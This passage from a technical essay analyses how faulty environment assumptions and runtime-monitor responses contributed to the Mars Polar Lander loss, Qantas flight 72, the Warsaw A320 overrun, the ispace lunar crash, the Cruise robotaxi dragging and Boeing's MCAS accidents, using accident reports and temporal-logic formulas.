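and the rule it needed was

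□( shutdown → low ∧ contact )

The first formula allows the software to shut down the engines below 40 metres if it has ever registered contact, while the second requires the contact to be current. The formulas differ by one word, and the programs by one line that resets the variable at every reading. Engineers added that line for the next lander, planned for 2001.

A formal proof that the code met the software requirements would probably have succeeded despite the error, because those requirements never said that old readings must not count. A model checker could have found the four steps above if someone had given it the second formula and a model in which a sensor can produce any reading at any time. It would have found nothing if the model assumed that a faulty sensor stays on permanently. The project had tested the software with a sensor stuck on, and the software correctly ignored that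 sensor, which gave the engineers some confidence that it worked.

### Probable, not proven

Nobody knows whether a false signal occurred during the lander's descent, because the project had decided, to save money, that it would send no data then. The board's evidence comes from the code and from tests on the ground, including two runs with the 2001 lander's legs in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. The false signals from the three legs lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first run and 16, 12 and 25 milliseconds in the second. In each run, one leg's signal lasted more than 20 milliseconds, which was long enough to shut down the engines.

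These results apply only if the lander was still working when it began the final part of its descent. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* calls the evidence for an engine shutdown "compelling," but also lists loss of control, a heat shield damaged by a micrometeoroid and a landing site that the lander could not survive as plausible causes.

The loss of two small probes that travelled on the same spacecraft is another reason for caution. They were supposed to separate before the lander entered the atmosphere and to hit the ground about 60 kilometres from it, but they were never heard from either. A single earlier failure could explain all three losses, while an engine shutdown explains only the lander's. But the JPL board identified four plausible ways the probes could have failed, and the project had never put a complete, powered probe through an impact test. The board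 had "little doubt" about the lander, which seems fair given the test results, but the spacecraft left no record of its last minutes to confirm that judgement.

### Who knew about the hazards?

Uber knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. Its training course for operators included dummies that did so, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians while the software was driving. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The company had left this hazard largely to the operator instead of the software. That can be defensible in a test programme, since people expect an unfinished system to have gaps, but the NTSB said that other layers of protection then have to cover them. Uber did without two such layers, the second operator and Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

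The interaction between the path rules was harder to foresee. Discarding an object's history when its class changes makes some sense, because the earlier classification may have been wrong. The rule does serious harm only when the software keeps changing an object's class, which can easily happen with a person pushing a bicycle. An engineer could have listed "pedestrian away from a crosswalk" as a hazard, added a crossing goal for pedestrians, and still have missed the woman in Tempe, because the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

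On Mars Polar Lander, the project's own test data contained evidence of the hazard, since a test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signals. Two weeks later, engineers reviewed the touchdown code line by line without considering those signals, and the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend. The JPL board writes that the project understood the signals, but also that the programmers and systems engineers did not know about them. Both can be true if the people who tested the legs never told the people who wrote the code. Much of the development staff was working 60 hours a week, and many key technical areas depended on a single person.

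The project had two more chances to catch the error. In June 1998 engineers unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but the sensors were wired wrongly and registered nothing. Technicians corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads to confirm that the sensors now worked, but they did not unfold the legs again.

Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior specialists listed the ways it could fail, including a premature touchdown signal. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, described the software's design and testing, which left the team with no concerns. The flaw emerged during a test of the 2001 lander, when an engineer pressed the touchdown-simulation button too early and immediately released it. Later in the test, the software shut down the engines before the lander had landed.

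## What happens when it assumes the wrong environment?

On 7 October 2008, false sensor data made an Airbus A330 pitch down during Qantas flight 72. The engineers who designed the aircraft's flight controls had identified this danger in their safety assessment and given the flight computers rules to prevent it. The rules didn't prevent it because they assumed that a faulty sensor unit would fail only in certain ways, which did not include the way this unit failed.

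The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three sensor units began to send wrong values. Two minutes later, the flight computers pushed the nose down so abruptly that almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. The captain pulled back on his sidestick about a second later, but at first this had no effect, and the aircraft lost 690 feet before it began to climb. After a second, milder pitch-down less than three minutes later, the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

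After a three-year investigation, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) attributed the accident to a rare fault in the sensor unit combined with a gap in the rules for screening the unit's data (*In-flight upset*, 2011).

### Screening three readings

The angle of attack is the angle at which the oncoming air meets the wing. If it grows too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. To prevent this, the A330's computers automatically lower the nose when the angle passes a limit, and the pilots cannot counter the command while it lasts. This protection is a runtime monitor with a fallback response. Because it depends entirely on the angle it receives, a second monitor screened the angle first.

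The angle came from three units, each with its own sensor, and the computers compared the three values 25 times a second. For most other quantities they used the median, the middle value of the three, because one wrong value cannot shift the median far if the other two agree. But angle sensor 1 is on the left side of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, sensors 2 and 3 can both be wrong in the same way, which makes the median wrong too.

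Airbus therefore used the average of units 1 and 2. An average lets through half of any error in one of them, so the computers also followed these rules:

- In normal operation, limit how fast the angle in use can change.
- If unit 1 or unit 2 strays too far from the median, ignore the current values and use the last good angle for 1.2 seconds.
- If any unit stays too far from the median for more than one second, reject its air data for the rest of the flight.
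- At the end of the 1.2 seconds, take a fresh average and use it at once, without comparing the units and without limiting the change.

The last rule forced the computers to take a fresh value between holds. This looks careless, but Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could fly on an old angle during rapid manoeuvres. If a second hold could have started straight after the first, a fault could have left the computers without a current angle for much longer.

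The one-second and 1.2-second periods also worked well together. If a unit's value jumped and stayed wrong, the computers rejected the unit after one second and averaged the two healthy units at 1.2 seconds. If a unit produced a single short spike, its value was right again by the time the computers needed it. A slow drift had a small effect until it reached the threshold, when the computers treated it like a jump.

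### The second spike

On flight 72, unit 1 sent spike after spike, with correct values in between. Unit 2 worked normally throughout. Airbus's simulations reproduced the first pitch-down with the following sequence, in which time runs from the start of the first spike:

| Time | Angle from unit 1 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|
| Before the spike | about 2° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | jumps to a wrong value | 2.3°, from memory |
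| Less than 1 second | returns to about 2°, so the computers do not reject the unit | 2.3°, from memory |
| Just before 1.2 seconds | has jumped again, to 50.6° | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 to 1.6 seconds | still 50.6° | 26° |
| After 1.6 seconds | returns to about 2° | sinks gradually from 26° |

The 26° is the average of 50.6° from unit 1 and 2.3° from unit 2. In response, the computers moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose, to 10° nose-down. Four degrees came from the stall protection and six from a separate mechanism that counters the nose's tendency to rise at high speed.

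The limit on how fast the angle could change was meant to soften the effect of bad data, but here it prolonged that effect. The spike ended about 0.4 seconds after the computers had accepted it, but the limit made the angle they used fall gradually, so the nose-down command lasted about 1.8 seconds. A more extreme reading would have done less harm. If the average had exceeded 30°, the computers would have switched to a simpler mode without the stall protection, and the elevators would have moved about four degrees less.

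No recording shows the two spikes directly, because the unit sent its angle 16 times a second and the flight recorder stored it only once a second. Airbus varied the length of the second spike in its simulations until the elevators moved as they had on the flight. The second pitch-down was harder to match, and matching it required at least four spikes and two 1.2-second holds. Still, the fault messages that the computers logged fit this explanation, and the ATSB found evidence against the alternatives, such as turbulence or a pilot's input.

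The computers on flight 72 screened out almost all of the dozens of spikes, and only unlucky timing let the others through. The same unit had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in September 2006. False stall warnings came and went for half an hour, but nobody reported any effect on the flight path. That flight could easily have made it seem that the screening rules were adequate for this fault.

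### What the rules took for granted

A *fault model* describes how a component may fail. The sensor units are part of the screening software's environment, so their fault model is an environment assumption, like the grip of the road in the braking rule.

Airbus told the investigators it had assumed that its rules could handle any problem in a single unit. The ATSB found no evidence that anyone had formally stated this assumption in the safety assessment or the specification. The written requirement was much narrower. It required acceptable behaviour only if one of the three angles steadily rose or fell.

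The rules actually needed an assumption somewhere between the two. In a reconstruction (Airbus wrote no such formula), it is

□( ↑hold → ( □[0,1] bad ∨ □[1.2,1.2] ¬bad ) )

Here "hold" means the computers are using a remembered angle, and "bad" means the unit that caused the hold is too far from the median. The sign ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Whenever a hold begins, the unit must either stay bad for a full second, which is roughly when the computers reject it, or not be bad 1.2 seconds after the hold began.

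Written as a formula, the assumption looks strange, because nothing makes a faulty unit correct at that particular moment. Anyone who had seen the formula in 1992 might well have objected to it. But to write it, an engineer would first have had to work out how a faulty unit must behave for the rules to work, which takes about as much insight as finding the flaw.

Airbus wrote the functional requirements for the flight controls in SAO, a graphical language with formally defined symbols and strict rules for connecting them, so ambiguous English was not the problem. It generated the code for its simulations from these requirements. Flight 72 is therefore closer to a failure of a formal specification than the Uber crash or the loss of Mars Polar Lander. The formal language made it easier to implement the requirements correctly, and the software did what they required.

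### Why nobody found the path

Airbus introduced the flaw while fixing another problem. It had taken the first version of the screening rules, which had no 1.2-second hold, from the smaller A320. The A340 shares its flight control design with the A330, and on an A340 test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were both temporarily wrong and the computers rejected unit 1, which was right. Airbus then redesigned the rules and added the hold. The A320 kept its older rules, and the fault in the sensor unit would not have affected it significantly.

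The safety assessment of the redesigned version described the dangerous outcome almost exactly as it later occurred, as a "pitch-down command on the elevators that cannot be counteracted by the crew." Airbus classed this as hazardous, one step below catastrophic, and set a target of less than one occurrence in a billion flight hours. The assessment identified one path to the outcome, in which two units sent wrong angles at the same time, and calculated that this would be rarer than the target. That calculation may have been correct, but it did not cover what happened on flight 72, when only one unit was wrong.

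Airbus said it had also considered spikes from a single unit. It knew that spikes could occur on many flights, but in its experience there were very few on any one flight. If spikes are that rare, two of them will hardly ever be 1.2 seconds apart. But when a unit sends dozens of them in half an hour, that spacing becomes plausible.

The sensor unit's manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, could in principle have identified the missing fault. In its failure analysis of September 1992, it considered the unit's hardware failures one at a time and worked out how each would affect the output. None of the failures it listed produced frequent spikes. Airbus had also asked for the rates of ten kinds of wrong output, including a frozen value and a slow drift. The category "indeterminate output" was broad enough to include spikes, but the analysis did not discuss intermittent spikes. For the angle of attack,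 it gave a rate of 0.11 undetected failures of this kind per million flight hours. The rate did not show when the wrong values would occur, and the screening rules depended on that timing.

The division of work probably made this harder to notice. Airbus was responsible for fitting the systems together, so its specification for the sensor unit did not state how other systems would use the data. The people who analysed how the unit could fail therefore had no particular reason to ask about two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Those who had chosen the 1.2-second figure relied on an analysis that included no repeated spikes.

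The unit's processor had intermittently labelled values of other quantities as angle of attack and marked them as valid. Even after the accident, the ATSB could not establish what triggered this. It knew of three cases in more than 128 million hours of operation, and the third did not occur until December 2008.

The pitch-down was also extremely rare. A330s and A340s flew more than 28 million hours between 1992 and 2009, and flight 72 was the only known case. The ATSB points out that this rate, about 3.6 in 100 million flight hours, was acceptable for a hazardous outcome under the certification rules, but it is about 36 times Airbus's own target of one in a billion. If the true rate had met that target exactly, the chance of seeing a case in 28 million hours would have been about 3 per cent. A single event is weak evidence about a rate, but it suggests that the calculation in the safety assessment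 left something out.

### Would a broader requirement have helped?

The ATSB doubts that requiring the computers to cope with every possible failure of a single unit, not only a runaway, would have led to more analysis or testing. Airbus had already considered other kinds of failure and concluded that the design could handle them. A requirement to withstand repeated spikes would probably have worked better, but the ATSB thinks engineers would realistically have written it only if they had already known about this problem or a similar one.

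This argument is discouraging for anyone hoping to fix specifications by adding to them. The broad requirement would have been correct, and a formal version would have been precise, but the engineers would still have marked it as satisfied.

The investigators had more confidence in systematically examining what every type of input did to the rules in each mode of operation, and especially in the transitions between modes. They thought the designers could probably have found the flaw this way. It was in the transition from the remembered angle back to the current one. The ATSB could not determine how much of this examination Airbus had done in 1991 and 1992. It concedes that the task would be hard for a whole flight control system, but considers it easier to justify for a small change or a safety-critical function.

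The report also lists design features that would have prevented the accident or made it less severe. The computers could have limited how fast each of the three raw angles could change, rejected angles outside a plausible range, or compared the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch. These suggestions were made in hindsight, and Airbus would have needed a reason to accept the complexity each one adds.

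A crude test might have exposed the flaw. Suppose a simulated unit sends a wrong angle at random in half of its readings. It will almost never be wrong for a full second without a break, so the computers will not reject it. But it will be wrong at the end of about half of the holds, so the flaw would show up within seconds. To run this test, though, someone would have had to think such a fault was worth simulating, and judging by Airbus's experience of spikes, it was not.

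Until it could change the software, Airbus told pilots to switch off a unit that showed the relevant fault message. According to a safety notice from the ATSB (2011), the new rules have no 1.2-second hold, check the consistency of the three angles in additional ways, and reject a unit for the rest of the flight if its angle oscillates. Airbus also reviewed the rules for other measurements and found several that could mishandle repeated spikes, but only if one unit was already out of action, and none of these weaknesses was significant.

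### Landing on one leg

The sensors on Lufthansa flight 2904 had no such fault. The aircraft, an A320, landed in Warsaw on 14 September 1993, in heavy rain and a strong wind from the right, and ran off the end of the runway. A pilot and a passenger died.

After touchdown, an airliner slows down with its wheel brakes, with spoilers, which are panels on the wings that destroy lift, and with thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards. Spoilers and reversers could be disastrous if they deployed fully in the air, so the A320's logic released them only when the aircraft was "on the ground." The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the exact conditions. For the spoilers, the rule was

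(left load ≥ 6,300 kg ∧ right load ≥ 6,300 kg) ∨ (left wheels > 72 knots ∧ right wheels > 72 knots)

where the loads are those on the two main landing gear legs. The reversers needed the two loads, whatever the speed of the wheels.

This rule was easy to satisfy in an ordinary landing. The aircraft weighed about 59 tonnes, so even if the wings still carried three-quarters of the weight, the remaining quarter would be enough as long as the two legs shared it about equally.

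In Warsaw they did not. Other crews had reported wind shear, a sudden change of wind, so the pilots had added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as their airline's manual allowed, and banked right to counter the crosswind. The right leg touched the runway first, 770 metres from its start, at a ground speed of 170 knots. At that speed the wings still carried much of the weight, and the left leg carried too little of the rest. The pilots tried to brake and pulled the reverser levers, but the reversers did not deploy until the left leg was firmly down, nine seconds and 755 metres after the right one. The wheel brakes, which had a separate condition based on wheel speed, took about four seconds more.

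The aircraft left the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on. The crew had no way to override the logic.

The second half of the rule, which might serve as a backup if the struts do not compress, also required wheels to be turning on both legs. A wheel that barely touches the ground may not spin up, especially on a flooded runway, where a tyre can slide on a film of water (aquaplaning). The commission thought aquaplaning had probably affected the aircraft from the beginning of its landing run. So the conditions that kept the left strut from compressing could also keep the left wheels from turning.

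The A320's designers assumed that an aircraft on the runway would soon put weight on both main landing gear legs or spin the wheels on both. The pilots in a way assumed the same, since they took the right leg's contact for a complete touchdown. The bank, the extra speed and perhaps the water made the assumption false. On Mars Polar Lander, a contact signal from any one leg was enough to stop the engines, which probably shut down 40 metres too high. Requiring contact from both legs guards against that mistake but makes it more likely that the system will miss a real landing.

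How much the rule contributed to the accident is open to argument. The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and listed the aircraft's design among the things that affected their actions. The tailwind at touchdown was about 18 knots, well above the 10-knot limit, and the pilots could still have broken off the landing. However, the tower had given them outdated wind data, so they too had wrong information about the environment.

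A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the aircraft would have stopped about 40 metres before the end of the runway if all the braking systems had started working when the right leg touched down. This assumes that the aircraft would have slowed at the average rate it later achieved on the runway. The margin is too small to prove that a different rule would have saved the aircraft, particularly as tyres slide more easily on water at high speed. But a landing within the limits for speed and tailwind would have left enough runway for the nine-second delay, which supports the commission's emphasis on the crew.

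The commission recommended that Airbus look into an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers. This would let a pilot deploy them when the system wrongly registered the aircraft as in the air, but it would also allow this when the aircraft really was in the air.

In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, explored what a more formal description would add by redrawing the braking rules from the pilots' manual as diagrams that translate into a temporal logic. This exposed a number of ambiguities, such as conditions joined by "and" and "or" without brackets. The manual also said that the spoilers extend at "touch down," although the computers could not observe the touchdown itself.

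Ladkin proposed listing every variable that represents something in the outside world and pairing it with another that has "sensed" in its name. "Touchdown" is then a fact about the aircraft, and "sensed touchdown" is the result of the rule about loads and wheel speeds. This takes little effort and is probably worthwhile, since seeing both names in a formula prompts the reader to ask when they might differ. Someone still has to think of the cases where they do, such as a fast landing in the rain on one leg of the landing gear.

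### A cliff on the Moon

An assumption can also be reasonable when engineers adopt it and become false later, while the rule stays the same. This happened in April 2023 with the first lunar lander from the Japanese company ispace.

The lander calculated its altitude from its own motion and compared the result with readings from a laser rangefinder. The two agreed at first. Then the lander crossed a cliff about three kilometres high at the rim of a crater (ispace, *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements*, 2023). The ground dropped away and the measured altitude rose sharply. The reading was correct, but it differed from the calculated altitude by more than the software allowed, so the software treated the rangefinder as faulty and ignored it from then on.

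The lander carried out the rest of its planned descent at the wrong height. It slowed to less than one metre per second and calculated that its altitude was zero when it was about five kilometres up. The cliff accounts for three of those kilometres, and ispace did not explain the other two in its statement. The lander kept sinking slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell. An object that falls from five kilometres on the Moon hits the ground at about 125 metres per second.

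The filter assumed that a large gap between the calculated and measured altitude meant a broken sensor. Engineers at ispace designed it this way to make the lander "more robust against a sensor hardware failure," the company's chief technology officer, Ryo Ujiie, told reporters, according to SpaceNews. The fault model included a rangefinder that returns false readings, but not a working rangefinder above ground that suddenly drops by three kilometres.

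The assumption became false because ispace changed the landing site after completing its critical design review, a formal check of the finished design, in February 2021. Deccan Herald's *Software glitch led to Japanese moon lander crash, finds investigation* reports that the company chose Atlas, a crater more than 50 miles wide, because it seemed a more interesting place to land. Many landing simulations followed, but ispace admits that they did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route. The landing area itself may have been suitable, but the terrain on the way there caused the problem.

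This makes the case different from flight 72, where the assumption had been wrong since 1992 but the sequence of spikes that exposed it didn't occur for 16 years. A review of the lander's filter before the change of site could have correctly concluded that it was safe. Somebody had to review the filter again when the site changed, and this would have been easier if the specification had contained a sentence such as "the ground along the approach never rises or falls by more than a stated height within a few seconds." The people choosing the new site could have checked that against a map.

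Both systems had to choose between conflicting values, but the A330's computers had the advantage of three units. On flight 72, units 2 and 3 agreed throughout, and the computers would have chosen correctly if they had continued comparing the values once the 1.2 seconds were over. The lander's filter had only one calculated and one measured altitude. Two conflicting values can't produce a majority, so the filter needed a rule for which to use, and its designers chose the calculated altitude.

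A filter loose enough to accept a three-kilometre cliff would also accept a three-kilometre error from a broken rangefinder. A better repair would be to include the terrain along the route in the calculation, so that the software accepts a jump where the map shows a cliff. This replaces the old assumption with two new ones, that the map is right and that the lander's estimate of its position is too. The company said it would improve the software and widen the range of its simulations.

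It was reasonable to worry about a broken rangefinder. ispace's second lander was lost in June 2025, and Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon* reports that the company's investigation pointed to problems with the lander's speed and an altitude sensor.

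## What happens when the monitor's response does the harm?

A fallback response can injure someone even when the alarm that triggered it was correct. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian and correctly registered the collision. It stopped, then pulled over to the side of the road with the woman underneath it.

Five years earlier, a faulty sensor had caused MCAS, an automatic function on the Boeing 737 MAX, to push an airliner's nose down, and to do it again each time the pilots corrected it. Neither Cruise nor Boeing is known to have written these rules in formal logic.

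### Stop or pull over

Cruise's car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light at about 9:29 p.m. A pedestrian was crossing on the far side of the junction against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's, where the Nissan hit her and threw her back into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports in one filing. Exponent's timeline counts from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian:

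| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.5 metres from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steers to the right |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
| 5.8 | The software registers a fault in the wheel speeds |
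| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The command to move came from the Collision Detection Subsystem, a runtime monitor with several fallback responses. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the subsystem detected collisions and selected the car's response based on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car pulled over out of traffic, and in others it stayed where it was.

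The robotaxi pulled over to reach a *minimal risk condition*, the industry's term for a stable, stopped state meant to reduce the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the risk in this state need not be minimal. The stated scope of the standard that defines the term does not include safety.

### A leg in the next lane

The subsystem located an impact from the last position at which the car had tracked the object. Just before this impact, the car's own body hid most of the woman from its lidars, the laser sensors it used for tracking. They could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The subsystem therefore placed her beside the car and registered a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

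After a collision, the subsystem treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a possible pedestrian, so the car did not need to recognise her as a person to respond correctly. It drove off even though its software was treating her as a possible pedestrian.

A mapping error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over manoeuvre was supposed to end, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. With a correct map, the car might not have moved at all, even though pulling over was the wrong response.

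Cruise blacked out the table of responses in the published report, so the exact rule is not public. The public material suggests that the rule used the side of the impact as a proxy for whether anyone was under the car, which mattered more. The reports describe no separate check for a person under the car.

Cruise recalled all 950 units of driverless software that contained the subsystem. After three weeks of searching its driving data and running simulations, it estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company's cars had driven just over five million miles, so it could easily have missed the flaw on the road. But if 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 10 million miles in 15 weeks and 100 million in about three years. The day after the crash, the chief executive called it an "edge case" and kept the fleet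 running. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, partly because the state said the company had not disclosed the dragging, and Cruise paused its driverless cars two days later.

According to Cruise, the car would have remained stationary with the updated software. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that Cruise had ceased operating by the time the agency closed its investigation in January 2025.

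### The wheel-speed check

Cruise had programmed the car to travel up to 100 feet to find a place to stop. It stopped after 20 feet because its left rear wheel was spinning on the woman's leg and so turned at a different speed from the other three. A diagnostic check registered this as a failed wheel speed sensor, according to a passage from the Quinn Emanuel report in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging a Pedestrian Was*. The software then put the car into a "degraded state" and stopped it.

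The diagnosis of a faulty sensor was wrong, but stopping was right. This is an argument for generic monitors, which check that values that normally agree still do. Such a check can work without anyone having listed "pedestrian under the rear axle" as a hazard. The check in this case also didn't depend on the object tracking that had put the woman in the wrong place, so the tracking error could not defeat it.

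Relying on this would be a mistake, though, because the check took four seconds to react after the car moved off, and it worked only because part of her body was under a wheel. Exponent calls the car's response an "immediate stop", but the car took another three seconds to stop. Koopman thinks that fits a different entry in Cruise's list of degraded states, in which the car slows gradually.

The outcome depended heavily on the response Cruise had assigned to the wheel-speed fault. Cruise ranked degraded states from one to five. In the third, the car pulls over to the side of the road, and in the fifth, it stops quickly in its lane. If Cruise had assigned the fault to the third state, the prescribed response would have been the manoeuvre the car was already carrying out. A generic check detects that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause, so its response has to be tolerable for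 a wide range of causes, as stopping usually is on a city street at 7 mph.

### Two accounts of one crash

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. It named the car's mistaken detection of a side impact as the root cause of the dragging and concluded that the first collision might have been unavoidable. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, used the same two reports but judged the car's design much more harshly.

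Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the first collision with the woman only if its software had commanded the brakes at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which is when she landed in its lane. Koopman uses the same figure to argue that the laws of physics did not rule out stopping in time. That is true only for a car that reacts instantly. A rough calculation from Exponent's braking figures suggests that a car with a reaction time of a quarter of a second would have hit her at about 12 mph instead of 18.6. The software took about half a second, so a faster system could have made the collision less severe, though it probably would not have prevented it.

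Koopman has a stronger case about the seconds before that. The car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California's rule for drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the paths the software predicted for the two were already consistent with a collision, but it did not account for how a collision could affect the car's own lane. Some Cruise staff thought it was unrealistic to expect the car to do this. Exponent accepts that the lack of anticipation contributed to the crash, but thinks a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

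Exponent and Koopman differ most over the restart. Exponent attributes it to a wrong classification. Koopman objects to the rule that used the classification, because it let a car decide by itself, a twentieth of a second after stopping, to drive on after hitting a presumed pedestrian. Sensor and map errors will happen again, so the rule has to be safe despite them. Koopman's argument is more convincing here, and Exponent comes close to conceding it when it writes that an attentive human driver "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation."

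Koopman would have made the car wait for Cruise's remote operators in Arizona. They were connected within about five seconds of the impact, so the car would have had to stand still roughly three seconds longer before a person could look at its cameras. It is less certain that this person would have kept it still. One operator reported seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. But a Cruise manager's prepared explanation the next morning was that remote assistance had described the crash as a minor collision, after which the car was designed to pull over.

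The two accounts also differ in scope. "No software fault" is a finding about verification, so the rule itself could still be bad. Exponent excluded Cruise's overall safety systems from its review, while Koopman was mainly interested in whether the design was safe. But Koopman had no access to the underlying data and had to assume that the blacked-out passages would not contradict the rest. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith criticises how much Cruise removed, including even the number of cameras on the car.

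### The case for pulling over

Cruise had good reasons to want its cars out of the road. Another driver can hit a car stopped in a traffic lane, and a stranded car can hold up an ambulance. Cruise's cars had already obstructed emergency crews in San Francisco, and the press had widely covered the traffic jams they caused. Koopman suspects that this criticism influenced the design and agrees that clearing the road quickly is desirable.

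Stopping can also injure people directly. NHTSA found that hard braking by automated vehicles from Zoox, another robotaxi company, contributed to four collisions. All four involved vulnerable road users (a category that includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists), and three caused injuries.

These are arguments against braking too hard or blocking a road for a long time, but not much of an argument against pausing for a few seconds. Cruise's car had already stopped in the outermost lane of a street with a 25 mph limit before it moved off again. The balance might be different on a motorway, where a car standing in a fast lane endangers its passengers and anyone lying underneath it.

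A pause helps only if it ends at the right time. In May 2025 someone on an electric scooter ran into a stationary Zoox robotaxi and fell to the ground beside it. The car then started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), which covers 270 vehicles, explains that below half a metre per second the software could fail to detect a person lying right next to the car. This rider really was at the side, so even a correct report of a side impact would have been poor evidence that it was safe to drive off.

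### More than twenty nose-down commands

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the model before it, and at a high angle of attack they tend to push the nose up. To counteract this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the original rule for activating MCAS. The system became active when the pilots were flying by hand, the flaps were fully retracted, and the angle of attack was above a threshold. A high reading from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors was enough to meet the last condition.

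On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20° higher than the right one. MCAS trimmed the nose down for 10 seconds by moving the stabiliser. The pilots trimmed it back up with the switches on their control wheels, and about five seconds after they finished, MCAS trimmed it down again. Extending the flaps stopped this for almost two minutes. After the crew retracted them, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots did not fully counter the last few commands. All 189 people on board died.

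The second accident, on 10 March 2019, killed all 157 people on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The left sensor's reading had jumped to 74.5°, about 59° higher than the right sensor's. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports four MCAS activations.

MCAS was designed to repeat its command. According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, it reset whenever a pilot released the trim switch and acted again five seconds later if the angle reading was still high. This makes sense when the angle really is too high, because the aircraft still needs the correction that the pilot interrupted. But with a faulty sensor, each correction by the pilots reset MCAS, which then commanded the nose down again.

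Limiting each activation does little good if the number of activations is unlimited. Suppose MCAS trims the nose down for 10 seconds and the pilots trim it back up at the same speed for only eight. Each round leaves two seconds of nose-down trim, so after five rounds the stabiliser is as far out of position as after one complete activation that nobody countered, and the next activation starts from there. The regulator's final review, FAA (2022), therefore treats the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of trim as separate safety issues.

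Boeing relied on the pilots to deal with a false activation. It followed FAA guidance under which they would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, an article on the Indonesian investigators' findings. On flight 302, the captain first trimmed against MCAS about 12 seconds after it activated.

Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. But it did not simulate the faulty sensor, which on the two real flights also caused conflicting speed and altitude readings and set off the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The crews therefore had several problems to recognise at once, rather than the single one given to the simulator pilots. The Indonesian investigators also faulted Boeing for not considering repeated MCAS activations.

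On the previous flight of the Lion Air aircraft, a different crew had the same fault, switched off the electric trim after several activations and flew on to their destination. This gives the assumption some support, because it shows that a crew could find the solution, but it doesn't show that crews could be expected to find it in three seconds.

MCAS was also designed to return the stabiliser to its previous position once the measured angle of attack fell below the threshold. This reversal relied on the same sensor that had triggered MCAS, and on flight 610 that sensor, the left one, read too high throughout.

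Switching MCAS off did not restore the aircraft's trim either. The crew of flight 302 apparently used the cutout switches, which stopped MCAS but also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim. With the nose still out of trim, they had to keep pulling on the control column. The flight data suggest that the switches were on again about half a minute before the crash. The pilots made two very short nose-up corrections, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

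Boeing's revised version changes all three parts of the rule:

| | Original MCAS | Revised MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | High angle from one sensor | High angle from both sensors, with MCAS disabled if they differ by 5.5° or more |
| **Repetition** | Five seconds after the pilots release the trim switch, any number of times | Once for each high-angle event |
| **Amount of trim** | Limited for each activation | Limited in total |

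The 5.5° figure comes from an FAA official's congressional testimony, reported by Shepardson (2019), and the limit on total trim comes from the aviation news site AVweb. ispace's lunar lander needed one of its two conflicting altitudes. But the 737 can fly without MCAS, as Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* points out, so Boeing didn't have to choose between sensors that disagree.

The new limit on repetition would be weak by itself, because repeated spikes from a single sensor, like the one on Qantas flight 72, could look like separate high-angle events. The comparison with the other sensor and the limit on total trim protect against this.

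### What to write down about a response

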